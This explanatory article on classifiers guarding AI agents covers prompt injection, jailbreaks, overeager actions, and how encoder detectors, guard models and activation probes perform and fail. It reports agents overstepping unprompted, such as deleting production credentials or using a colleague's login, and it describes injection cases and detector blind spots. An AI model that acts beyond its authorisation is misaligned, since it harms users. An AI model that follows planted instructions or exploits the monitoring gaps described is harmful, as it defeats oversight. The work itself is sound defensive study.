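# Jailbreak and Tool-Call Classifiers as Gates on AI Agents: What They Catch and What Quarantine Costs

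## How classifiers guard an AI agent, and the two errors they make

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading what they return until it finishes a task. The tools might search a mailbox, run a shell command or move money. Strangers wrote much of the text the tools return, and some may have written it to take control of the agent. Agents also do damage on their own, by misreading a request or going too far with it. Developers therefore put gates around agents, which are checks that can stop text from reaching the agent or stop a tool call from running.

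Many of these gates are classifiers, models that score how likely an item is to be harmful. A text classifier scores incoming text, and a tool-call classifier scores an action the agent proposes, before it runs. Tool-call gates are already routine. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, since August 14, 2026, new sessions of the company's coding agent on its Pro, Max and Team plans use an automated check by default instead of requiring the user to approve each action.

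### One task, step by step

Suppose an assistant has access to a user's email and bank account, and the user types, "Find the invoice from the printing company and pay it." *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle OpenAI's coding agent runs to handle a request, and an email assistant works the same way. The software around the model, often called the harness, sends the model a prompt containing the request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function. Here it returns a call to search the mailbox for the printer's invoice.

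The harness runs the search, appends the matching emails to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The emails include an invoice for $480 and an account number, and the model returns a second call, to pay $480 to that account. The harness runs the payment, appends the bank's confirmation and queries the model again. The model then returns a message for the user, and the turn ends. This turn took two tool calls, but a turn can take hundreds.

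The model never executes anything itself, so another program can always step in between its request for a payment and the payment. The prompt is the weak point because it puts the user's request and a stranger's email in the same stream of text. Generative models have no separate channels for data and instructions, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) explains, so whoever controls the email can try to give the model orders.

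### Where a check can sit

A check can run at three points in the invoice task: on the user's message before the first query to the model, on each tool output before the harness appends it, and on each proposed call before the harness runs it. Microsoft lists four intervention points for agents on its Foundry platform, the fourth being the final answer to the user. Its Agent Control Specification has eight, including the agent's start-up and shutdown. A check on the final answer can hold back harmful text, but it runs too late to stop the payment.

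*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a check on tool calls has to wait for the model's output and process more data than a check on inputs. This takes more time and computation, but the check can stop attacks that looked harmless in the input.

A check's placement also limits what it can do. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect on a computer, and compared them with the places where developers put controls. By their analysis, five of the paths bypass every control in front of or inside the agent's harness, and only monitoring in the operating-system kernel can cover them. In OpenAI's toolkit, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, according to its developer guide *Guardrails and human review*. OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect.

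### Four sources of harm

NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's main user that aims to get around restrictions on what the model may output. The invoice assistant would face one if its own user tried to talk it into helping with fraud.

In a prompt injection, a third party puts instructions in content that the agent reads, such as an email telling the assistant to send money somewhere else. The user is often the victim. OpenAI lists attachments, calendar invites, shared documents and arbitrary web pages among the places where a browsing agent may encounter such instructions. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, and one that outside researchers reported in 2025 was written as an ordinary work email and succeeded in half of the tests.

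An agent can take an overeager action without any attacker, by trying to help and going beyond what the user authorised. For example, an agent asked to pay one invoice might find two more that are overdue and pay those as well. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an overeager action as one that the user's prompt does not authorise, explicitly or implicitly, and that either changes something or reads something sensitive. In one of the paper's scenarios, the user casually asks the agent to tidy up a folder of five files. Three of the four coding agents tested deleted the only copy of a set of production credentials.

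How often this happens depends heavily on the set-up. Across 500 such scenarios, Qu and colleagues measured overeager behaviour in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs for three agent products with permissive defaults, and in 0.2% to 4.5% for a fourth that stops to ask. They built the scenarios to separate cautious agents from careless ones, so these are not everyday rates. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) started from real coding sessions and used another model to steer each one towards a situation that might tempt the agent to overstep. When the agent's own login failed and a colleague's was in a nearby file, the three models tested used the colleague's login in 1 to 6 out of 100 sessions.

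An honest mistake is an error of fact. The agent stays within what it takes the request to be, but it has something wrong. The examples in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* include an agent that takes a shared resource for a test copy. The invoice assistant might pay last month's bill a second time because the two emails look alike. Simpler slips belong here too, such as a call that lacks a required parameter. (Anthropic's own list of threats has no jailbreak. Its fourth entry is a misaligned model pursuing a goal of its own, which the company says it does not currently see in practice.)

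| Source of harm | Check on the user's message | Check on tool outputs | Check on proposed calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Can catch the attempt | Nothing to find | Can catch a call that is harmful in itself |
| Prompt injection | Nothing to find | Can catch the planted text | Can catch a call that departs from the request |
| Overeager action | Nothing to find | Nothing to find | Can catch it by comparing the call with the request |
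| Honest mistake | Nothing to find | Nothing to find | Can catch a malformed call; can catch a wrong fact only with the right fact to hand |

A text classifier cannot be the whole gate, because the cases in the lower half of the table contain no hostile text for it to find. In *MAS-Guard*, Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026) therefore built a separate check for each column. One looks for injected instructions in the user's turns, another looks for them in tool results, and the third tests whether the user's intent and the context support a call that changes something. A simple rule may be enough for plain slips. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes rule-based checks that return feedback, such as a note about a missing user ID, so that the agent can correct the call and try again.

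The entries in the right-hand column are less certain than they look, because each depends on what information the check receives. A jailbreak can pass a test of authorisation because the user did ask for the action, so the check needs a separate standard of harm. Prompt injection poses a different difficulty, because the check may not see the injected text. Anthropic's tool-call classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's calls. The company strips out tool outputs so that hostile text cannot sway the classifier, and reasons that an attempt to send passwords to an unknown server will not match the user's request, whatever prompted it.

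That holds for passwords but less well for the invoice. The user never typed an account number, so a classifier given only "pay the printing company" and "send $480 to this account" cannot tell the printer's account from a thief's. Anthropic accepts a similar limitation in its classifier, which cannot tell whether the agent looked up a particular job on a computing cluster or made it up if the user never named it. The check on the email or a stored list of known payees has a better chance of catching the diverted payment. Some injections lead to no suspicious call at all. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) treats those that only change how the agent answers the user's own question as a separate class.

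### Why fixed rules are not enough

A list of known payees is a fixed rule, which has the advantage of giving the same result however persuasive the email was. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker whose employer has a system that caps refunds because people will sometimes deceive the worker. A $500 limit on payments works the same way.

Such a rule cannot account for intent. An assistant that pays bills needs the payment tool, so a permission list that bans the tool makes the assistant useless, and one that allows it lets through the duplicate payment as well as the correct one. Anthropic describes a user who asked its coding agent to "clean up old branches". The agent began deleting branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only those on the local machine. The same command would have been fine if the user had named the branches on the server.

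Sandboxes and user approval, the older alternatives to classifiers, also have drawbacks. A sandbox isolates the tools from the rest of the system, which is safe, but according to Anthropic, each new capability has to be configured and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation. Asking the user to approve each action can in principle catch actions the user didn't intend, but Claude Code users approved 93% of requests, and people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention.

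A classifier can weigh the request and the call together, which fills a gap that rules leave, but it offers no guarantee. NIST warns that detection systems are open to attack and may fail in the same cases as the model they monitor. OpenAI says that input filters do not usually catch fully developed injections, because recognising one amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. In its developer guidance on security work, OpenAI calls for independent limits on files, network access and identity alongside any review of individual calls. The same approach seems right for payments, where a spending cap limits the loss if the classifier misjudges whether an invoice is the one the user meant.

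### Counting the errors

A classifier can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a harmless item it flags, and a false negative is a harmful item it lets through. In an invented example, 50 of 1,050 tool outputs carry an injection.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | 45 (caught) | 5 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Harmless | 40 (false positives) | 960 (correctly passed) | 1,000 |

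The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags, here 40 out of 1,000, or 4%. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful items that it passes, here 5 out of 50, or 10%. Recall is one minus the FNR, here 90%. The same arithmetic works for proposed tool calls, with harmful and harmless calls in the rows. Nearly half of the 85 flagged outputs in the first column are harmless, because harmless outputs are so much more common.

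The classifier only produces scores, and a developer picks the threshold above which an item is flagged. Raising this threshold might cut the number of harmless outputs the same classifier flags from 40 to 10, which lowers the FPR to 1%, but also cut the number of injections it catches from 45 to 30, which lowers recall to 60%. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only a better classifier reduces both.

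Neither rate measures harm directly. An injection that passes the gate may still fail because the agent ignores it. For this reason, *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, separately reports the share of attacks that get past the guardrail and the attack success rate, which is the share that get past it and also draw the harmful response from the model. False positives add up over a task. If each harmless output has a 4% chance of being flagged, and the chances are independent, a task with ten harmless outputs has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm.

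### What quarantine costs

The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens to flagged text. Quarantine withholds it from the agent's normal flow by dropping it, isolating it or holding it for a person to review. Text that never reaches the agent cannot hijack it, but the agent may have needed that text and cannot use it.

Liu studies the simplest arrangement, in which the deployment drops a flagged tool output or stops the task and asks a human. He counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of its harmless outputs. In one example, similar to the invoice case, a user asks a banking agent to update a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a two-word confirmation. PIGuard, a text classifier from 2025, gives that confirmation a score of 1.00, the highest possible, so a deployment that drops flagged outputs fails the task even though there is no attack.

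Invoices are hard to classify for the same reason. They consist largely of instructions (pay this amount, by this date, to this account), so a classifier trained to look for instructions may well flag a legitimate one. If the gate then drops the email, the assistant can't pay the bill because it doesn't have the amount or the account number.

Even when a classifier correctly flags a tool's output, dropping the whole output can discard genuine records, because an attacker usually controls only part of it, such as one calendar entry or one product review. Anthropic avoids that loss in Claude Code by passing suspect output to the agent with a warning, but any planted instructions then reach the agent too.

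## Building a classifier for incoming text

Developers build text classifiers in three main ways. They fine-tune a small model to sort text into two classes, ask a larger model a yes-or-no question about the text, or read the agent's internal activations. All three methods learn from labelled examples, so the developer has to decide early what counts as an attack.

### Harmful text and hijacking text

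Many safety classifiers look for harmful content. Llama Guard, a family of models from Meta, checks a message against a list of hazards and outputs "safe" or "unsafe". This is useful when a user asks for help with a violent crime.

It is much less useful against prompt injection. Suppose a fraudster gets a line into the printing company's email saying that its bank details have changed. Nothing in that line is violent, hateful or obscene. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* that injections can direct an agent's actions without appearing harmful. The sample injection on Meta's page for *Prompt Guard 86M*, a 2024 classifier, is a polite request to recommend one product over all others.

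The opposite mismatch also occurs. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the successor to that classifier labels text malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, "regardless of whether the prompt is potentially harmful". By that definition, a request for something dangerous is benign if it makes no such attempt. A developer who wants to stop both kinds of text needs two classifiers, or one guard model that checks for both.

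Injections are also hard to define from the text alone. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) counts text in a tool output as an injection when it asks the agent to do something the user didn't request. A classifier that receives only the tool output can't apply that test because it doesn't have the user's request, so it has to go by what attacks usually look like.

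The first Prompt Guard had a separate "injection" label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally. Meta dropped the label from version 2 because it found the objective too broad to be useful. Version 2 targets explicit, known attack patterns, which do not include the line about new bank details. This is a large gap if OpenAI is right that the most effective attacks now read like ordinary work emails.

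### Small encoders

An encoder is a language model that turns a passage into numbers instead of continuing it with more text. Prompt Guard 2 comes as two encoders with 86 million and 22 million parameters, both built on DeBERTa, a family of open models from Microsoft. (Those counts leave out the numbers that represent the vocabulary. Liu lists the full sizes as 279 million and 71 million.)

The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The encoder processes them together, and a final layer produces one number for "malicious" and one for "benign", here m and b. A standard formula turns the pair into a score between 0 and 1:

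score = exp(m) / (exp(m) + exp(b))

If m is 2 and b is −1, the score is 0.95. Clear cases score near 0 or 1. In the sample code for the first version of Meta's *Prompt Guard*, "Hello, world!" gets a jailbreak score of 0.001, and a message that tells the model to ignore its instructions and then asks for something unsafe gets 1.000.

Encoders are fast. In Meta's tests on an A100, a data-centre chip, the larger model classified 512 tokens in 92.4 milliseconds and the smaller one in 19.3. The smaller model is noticeably weaker in languages other than English, because Meta had no multilingual version of its base model to start from.

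Both models can process only 512 tokens at a time, or a few hundred words. Meta advises developers to split longer text into segments and scan them in parallel. The whole text then receives the highest score of any segment. Liu applied this rule to Prompt Guard, and DragonHPC's *dragon.ai.inference.prompt guard utils.PromptGuard* documents a software library that uses the same rule.

Taking the maximum makes sense because an injection may occupy one sentence of a long page. A web page of 10,000 tokens makes 20 windows. If one of them scores 0.99 and the rest score 0.01, the maximum is 0.99, but the average is only 0.06. But taking the maximum also makes false alarms add up across windows, as they do across the outputs in a task. If each window has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a clean page of that length has an 18% chance of being flagged. A false-positive rate measured on short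 messages is therefore a poor guide to the rate on long documents.

Windows can also split an instruction in two, and neither part may look suspicious. F5's *Prompt Guard*, the documentation for a commercial gateway, describes overlapping windows as the remedy. The gateway lets developers set the window size from 32 to 512 tokens. According to the documentation, smaller windows may be faster but can miss context. Most of the detectors Liu tested don't use windows and cut the input off at their limit, so a developer should check what happens to the end of a long document.

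### Guard models that answer a question

A generative guard model is a full language model fine-tuned to judge text. IBM's first Granite Guardian models had 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the Llama Guard models that IBM compared them with in 2024 had between 1 billion and 8 billion.

*Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes the prompt such a model receives. The prompt first tells the model that it is a safety agent, then gives the text to judge and a definition of the risk, and ends with an instruction to answer "Yes" or "No". The developer can change the definition without retraining the model. Llama Guard's standard prompt lists all its hazards together, so one answer covers the whole list.

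The jailbreak criterion in IBM's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, the page for the April 2026 version, covers "deliberate evasion of an AI system's built-in safeguards or ethical boundaries", often through prompts crafted to obtain restricted or inappropriate content. The criterion can catch quite mild cases. In IBM's worked example for the previous version, a user asks the model to play a bad doctor who makes mean comments, and to diagnose a headache. The guard model flags this as a jailbreak. A company that runs a role-playing game would probably consider that a false positive.

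The line about new bank details doesn't clearly meet this criterion either, because it doesn't evade any of the AI system's safeguards. A developer could write a different criterion, such as "the text asks the assistant to do something the user did not request," and include the user's request in the prompt. Granite Guardian accepts custom criteria, but IBM says they require testing.

### Turning a yes or no into a score

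A bare "yes" or "no" gives the developer no threshold to adjust. The probabilities behind the answer do. Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Padhi and colleagues take the 20 most likely tokens at the point where the answer goes, and add up the probabilities of all those that contain "yes" in any spelling. They do the same for "no". The score is then

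risk = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

They compute it through logarithms, which comes to the same thing. Adding up the spellings can change the result. In this invented example, "No" is the most likely single token, so the model would write "No":

| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "No" | 0.32 |
| "Yes" | 0.30 |
| "yes" | 0.18 |
| All other tokens | 0.20 |

The two forms of "yes" add up to 0.48, so the score is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.32), or 0.60. A gate with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the text even though the written answer is "no".

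Not all software exposes these probabilities. The Llama Guard wrapper that Mozilla.ai documents in *Llama Guard* returns a verdict but no score, so a developer who wants to trade missed attacks against false alarms has to query the model directly.

A classifier can also return a score instead of a yes or no. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) prompts an ordinary language model to grade a user's message from 0 to 9, then averages the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. It does this once for how malicious the message is and once for how benign, subtracts the benign grade from 9, and averages the two results. A message graded 7 for malice and 3 for benignness scores 6.5, the average of 7 and 6. The method needs no training, but each message takes two queries.

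### What a reasoning mode adds

Granite Guardian 4.1 can also write out its reasoning before it answers, so a human reviewer can read that reasoning when the gate flags an email. The reviewer shouldn't rely on it too much, because IBM warns that it may not reflect what actually led to the answer.

Reasoning did not make the model better at spotting harmful content. On IBM's safety benchmarks, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.79 without reasoning and 0.78 with it. Reasoning might help more with injections in tool outputs, which those benchmarks don't include, because the model would have to compare the text with the user's request.

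Reasoning makes the classifier slower, because the model has to generate every word of it before the verdict. Mozilla.ai's *GraniteGuardian* documentation mentions higher latency and longer output, and the reasoning mode is off by default. Reasoning probably also makes the score less useful. Once the model has generated reasons for one answer, the other is likely to have a probability close to zero, so few texts will have scores in the middle, where a threshold could separate them.

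Guard models are slow compared with encoders, even without reasoning. Kale and Vishwanath report that a detector based on a large language model takes about a second per item. IBM recommends the main Granite Guardian models for monitoring and spot checks where moderate cost and latency are acceptable, and suggests much smaller models where the limits are stricter. It has trained and tested them only on English.

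### Probes on the agent's own activations

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input. For an agent, the hidden state just before it replies is a good input because the model has by then processed the whole conversation, including the latest tool output.

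Dong and colleagues built their probes in four steps:

1. They ran agents on simulated tasks with attacks planted in the tool outputs.
2. They recorded the hidden state, h, at the point where each reply begins.
3. They labelled that point positive if the latest tool output contained an attack, whether or not the agent went on to obey it.
4. They trained a set of weights, w, and a constant, b, so that the score σ(w·h + b) came out high for positives and low for negatives.

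Here w·h multiplies each number in the hidden state by its weight and adds up the results, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The agent's model computes h anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. But it needs access to the hidden states, which a developer who rents a closed model doesn't have. Dong and colleagues worked around this by feeding transcripts from other agents through a small open model and reading its hidden states. This worked about as well as each agent's own probe, although running a second model loses most of the savings in computation.

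Across eight open models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the probes scored 0.934 to 0.979 on AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The tests used applications, attacks and agent instructions that were absent from the training data. On one model, 256 training examples were enough to reach 0.909. The main figures are slightly inflated because Dong and colleagues picked the best layer of each model by its score on the same test.

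| Design | Input | Score | Typical size | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small encoder | A window of about 512 tokens | Probability of "malicious" | Tens to hundreds of millions of parameters | 19 to 92 milliseconds for Prompt Guard 2 |
| Guard model | The text and a written criterion | Probability of "yes" relative to "no" | 1 to 8 billion parameters | About a second |
| Probe | The agent's hidden state before it replies | Probability that the latest tool output carries an attack | One weight per number in the hidden state | Almost none beyond the agent's own work |

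### What the probes had learned

Kale and Vishwanath found that a classifier can pass this kind of test without reading the injection. In the standard set-up, the harmless examples come from the same runs as the attacks, before or after the agent read the injection. So the two groups also differ in when they occur and how much text the agent has just read.

To test how much position and length alone give away, a classifier was trained on seven numbers that describe the conversation, without the text or the hidden states. Four cover position, such as the step number and the count of tool outputs so far. The other three are the length of the prompt, the length of the latest tool output, and the total amount of text the tools have returned. This classifier reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the real probes on the same test.

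They then built two harder comparisons. A clean twin is the same moment in a run of the same task without the injection, and a look-alike has the attack's formatting around a harmless notice. Against clean twins, the seven-number classifier fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. The standard probes fell to a median of 0.87 in applications they had trained on, so they had also learned something about injections. But at the default threshold of 0.5, the probes flagged 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the look-alikes.

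To address this, Kale and Vishwanath added such cases to the training data as negatives. Each model's training set had roughly 450 to 580 attacks of one type, and for each attack they added a clean twin and a look-alike. They also added the other moments of the clean runs, and plain-text versions of the attacks as positives. The table shows the share of items that the same kind of classifier flagged at the default threshold when trained on the old data and on the new data. Each figure is the median over six open models.

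| Item | Familiar applications, old data | Familiar applications, new data | New applications, old data | New applications, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 59% | 17% | 39% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | 95% | 11% | 81% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | 81% | 33% | 58% | 15% |
| Attack in plain text (should be flagged) | 97% | 96% | 89% | 58% |

The clean twins worked because they matched the timing of the attacks. In a separate comparison, adding twins cut the false alarm rate on test twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of clean moments from other points in the conversation cut it only to 45%. Twins did little to reduce false alarms on the look-alikes, which needed their own negative examples.

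The bottom row shows a real loss in new applications. Kale and Vishwanath reply that, for four of the six models, the agent mostly ignored the attacks that the retrained probe missed. Among attacks that fooled the agent in new applications, the retrained probe caught 82% and the standard probe 80% when the threshold was set on the training applications. When the threshold was set on the new application's own traffic, the retrained probe caught 74% and the standard probe 87%. The new data is clearly worth having if the developer can train on the product's traffic, but less clearly so otherwise.

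False alarms add checking time even when a probe only sends suspicious text to a slower check. In familiar applications, with attacks in 1% of tool outputs, the standard probe at its default threshold sent 315,000 of every million outputs to the second check, and the retrained probe sent 74,000. If each check takes one second, that is about 88 hours of checking for the standard probe and 21 hours for the retrained one.

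These results also weaken Dong and colleagues' argument that their probes relied less on shortcuts as they added data. Their evidence was a shrinking gap between training and test scores, but a test set built in the same way contains the same shortcut, so the gap can close while the shortcut stays. Dong and colleagues have better evidence from two other benchmarks, where one model's probe reached 0.965, though they did not compare attacks there with clean twins. Kale and Vishwanath used only one benchmark, AgentDojo, which reuses the same attacker accounts, so some of the detection in familiar applications may come from recognising those accounts.

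### Where the positives come from

Jailbreak examples are fairly easy to collect, because people publish them and language models can write more. For Granite Guardian, Padhi and colleagues had three people independently label each of 7,000 prompt-response pairs. They also had language models generate harmful requests and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and ran automated attacks against two families of models. After the first round of labelling, they sent the annotators 1,000 examples that an early version of the classifier was least sure about.

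The annotators agreed less about jailbreaks than about any other category, with an agreement score of 0.725 compared with 0.82 to 0.89 for categories such as violence and profanity. Some of a jailbreak classifier's apparent errors will therefore be cases that people disagree about.

Positive training examples for tool outputs should be whole tool outputs with attacks planted in them. A collection of jailbreak messages is a poor substitute, because a jailbreak usually makes up the whole message, while an injection usually fills only a small part of a tool output, surrounded by field names, dates and brackets. A classifier trained on chat messages may flag a clean record for its unfamiliar format, or miss the one malicious sentence in a record. In Liu's comparison, the format of the training inputs mattered more than whether a detector had already seen the wording of an attack.

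### Why the negatives need instructions in them

If every instruction in the training data is an attack, a classifier can do well on that data by flagging all instructions. Jailbreak classifiers can similarly learn to flag alarming words. To counter this, Padhi and colleagues generated harmless requests that sound dangerous, working from examples such as how to smash a ball in tennis.

For tool outputs, the developer needs examples of harmless text that tells someone to do something. Real tool outputs are full of harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a meeting, as Kale and Vishwanath observe. Meta's guidance for the first Prompt Guard, reproduced in Microsoft's *Prompt Guard 86M*, instead assumed that third-party content would contain no text resembling a prompt, and so recommended a stricter filter there than for user messages. Kale and Vishwanath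 kept harmless instructions out of their training data, and the retrained probe still flagged a third of them in familiar applications, so adding them would be an obvious next step.

Matched negatives help other designs too. Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple classifier on word frequencies in the latest tool output, with no access to hidden states. Adding their matched negatives to the training data cut the share of look-alikes it flagged from 81% to 4% in familiar applications.

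The training objective can also reduce false alarms. For Prompt Guard 2, Meta added a penalty that discourages the model from fitting the harmless training examples too closely, to improve its handling of unfamiliar harmless text. On Meta's private English jailbreak test, recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 21.2% for the earlier version to 97.5% for the Prompt Guard 2 model of the same size. Meta credits the penalty, but it also expanded the training data, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

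The developer of the invoice assistant could start by running it on a clean mailbox and saving every tool output. Copies of those outputs with attacks planted in them would be the positives. The negatives would include the untouched originals as clean twins, and copies with a harmless notice in the same place and format as look-alikes. They should also include ordinary invoices, payment reminders, delivery instructions and genuine notices of changed bank details. Those notices are the hardest case because a fraudster can copy one word for word and change only the account number, and a classifier can't tell from the text whose account it is.

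## What classifiers of incoming text catch and miss

Most of the injections in researchers' tests are cruder than a forged notice of changed bank details, and the best classifiers catch most of them. Other classifiers flag so much harmless text that an agent behind them could hardly work. Liu measured both missed injections and false alarms on text that an agent's tools return, so his comparison is more useful for building a gate than tests on chat messages.

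### Fifteen detectors on the same tool outputs

Liu tested fifteen downloadable detectors from 2023 to 2026, and two general-purpose language models that he prompted to act as judges. His test items came from three public benchmarks:

- AgentDojo simulates an assistant with access to email, a calendar, travel bookings, a bank account and Slack. Its tools return records in YAML, a plain-text format of field names and values. It comes with its own attacks, all of which try to make the agent take some action.
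- τ-bench simulates customer-service agents for a shop and an airline, whose tools return records in another format, JSON. It has no attacks, so Liu took 62 from a further collection, InjecAgent, and put them in product names, which a marketplace seller would write.
- BIPIA plants attacks in emails, tables and answers to coding questions. It tests single pieces of text, with no agent calling tools.

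AgentDojo and τ-bench both supply the sequence of tool calls that solves each task. Liu ran those calls without any language model and recorded what the tools returned. Since he had not yet planted any attacks, he could be sure that all 339 outputs from AgentDojo and all 1,533 from τ-bench were harmless. He then planted the attacks, ran the same calls again, and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version.

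He had first searched the outputs for the text of the attack. This failed because AgentDojo breaks up long lines when it formats a record, so the search missed every instance of one type of attack and labelled those outputs harmless. A developer who makes this mistake will count correct detections as false alarms.

The table shows seven of the detectors. The columns on flagged outputs and blocked tasks use each detector's default threshold of 0.5. The recall columns use a separate threshold for each benchmark, set so that the detector flags 1% of the harmless items. This rate is low because an agent sees far more harmless outputs than attacks.

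| Detector | AgentDojo: harmless outputs flagged | AgentDojo: tasks blocked | AgentDojo: recall at 1% FPR | τ-bench: harmless outputs flagged | τ-bench: recall at 1% FPR | BIPIA: recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 (2024) | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 66.9% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard (2025) | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 11.0% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger model (2025) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 0.0% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
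| Prismor (2026) | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 46.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron (2026) | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 4.4% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Wolf Defender (2026) | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 0.0% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 0.7% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

With no attacker present, an agent behind ProtectAI v2 would fail more than two-thirds of its AgentDojo tasks and 80.3% of its τ-bench tasks. Horizon-Labs would block no AgentDojo tasks and 1.6% of τ-bench tasks, and it also catches the most injections on both benchmarks.

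Developers can't make PIGuard work well on AgentDojo by adjusting its threshold. At the default setting, it caught 73.1% of the injections but flagged 20.0% of the harmless outputs in the same runs. Raising the threshold until it flagged only 1% of harmless outputs cut recall to 2.1%. Some harmless outputs, such as the password confirmation that scored 1.00, are at the top of the scale, so a threshold high enough to let them through also lets through almost every attack.

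### Which results carry over to another agent

Liu ranked the detectors on each benchmark and used Kendall's τ, a statistic unrelated to τ-bench, to measure how well the rankings agreed. A value of 1 means the benchmarks put every pair of detectors in the same order, −1 means they disagree on every pair, and 0 means they agree on about half the pairs.

For false alarms, the value between the two agent benchmarks was 0.67, which means they agreed on roughly five pairs out of six. A detector that over-flags one agent's tool outputs will probably over-flag another's. But false alarms on ordinary prose are a poor guide to false alarms on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails.

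For recall at a 1% FPR, the rank correlation was 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks and 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, which is no better than a random ordering. With only fifteen detectors, the test could have missed a moderate correlation, but some detectors' results still differed widely between benchmarks. Prismor fell from 72.2% on AgentDojo to 15.2% on τ-bench, while Sheltron rose from 20.1% to 95.2%.

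Developers have relied on this kind of score. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, from November 2025, tested detectors on BIPIA's emails and tables and concluded that PIGuard was effective against indirect injection. PIGuard's recall was 96% on the emails and 94% on the tables. But the harmless items came from an unrelated set of prompts, so the test didn't measure how often PIGuard flags clean emails or tables. The published precision figures also imply that PIGuard flagged about a quarter of those harmless prompts.

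### What the detectors had trained on

Liu searched PIGuard's published training data for text from the benchmarks and found 1,116 full BIPIA inputs, including 31% of the benchmark's clean emails. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. The 95.1% score counts only the test half, and none of those attacks were in PIGuard's training data. This is fair by the usual standards of machine learning, but both halves come from the same generator and appear in the same kinds of email and table, so the score is weak evidence of how well PIGuard handles unfamiliar text.

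In Liu's tests, having seen an attack's wording in training did not visibly help PIGuard catch it when the surrounding text was new. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, though only as short prompts and never inside a tool output. On τ-bench, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs carrying one of those 53 attacks and 55.8% of the outputs carrying one of the other nine.

The success of Horizon-Labs supports the same conclusion. Its developers trained it partly on injections planted in documents and tool responses, and it scored highest on both agent benchmarks. Liu searched the five public sources its developers used for these injections and found no attacks from any of the three benchmarks, but his search finds only exact copies, so it could have missed paraphrases. Wolf Defender's close second place on AgentDojo deserves more suspicion, because its developers evaluated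 it on material built from AgentDojo's attacks and haven't published its training data.

Format and source labels also affect how often detectors flag harmless text. When Liu removed the YAML field names from AgentDojo's outputs and left only the values, PIGuard's false-alarm rate at the default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, with no loss of recall. PIGuard was still a poor detector on AgentDojo, where its recall at a 1% FPR rose only to 3.0%. Sheltron accepts a label for where the text came from, and labelling τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other" cut its false-alarm rate from 85.6% to 4.4%. Both changes take little work and are worth trying before replacing a detector.

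### Does the user's request help?

Liu gave the two judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each tool output together with the user's request, which the detectors didn't have. Liu asked them whether the output was meant to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for.

At a 1% false positive rate, the Qwen judge caught 57.4% of the injections on AgentDojo and 54.3% on τ-bench. The Llama judge caught 55.3% and 78.3%. These scores are respectable for models not trained for the task, but Horizon-Labs did much better with about a twentieth of the parameters. Both judges are small models from 2024 and Liu tried only one prompt, so a stronger judge might close the gap.

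He also tried giving the request to Sheltron, which has a slot that can hold it. Sheltron's false alarm rate on τ-bench rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Its documentation doesn't mention this use, and the model may not have been trained on such input. Adding the request to a classifier's input is unlikely to help unless the classifier was trained on examples that included requests.

### Injections unrelated to the task

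BIPIA groups its attacks by goal, and one group consists of instructions to do a harmless job unrelated to the user's task. With each threshold set at a 1% false positive rate on BIPIA, PIGuard caught 93% of these attacks, the first Prompt Guard caught 39%, and no other approach caught more than 20%.

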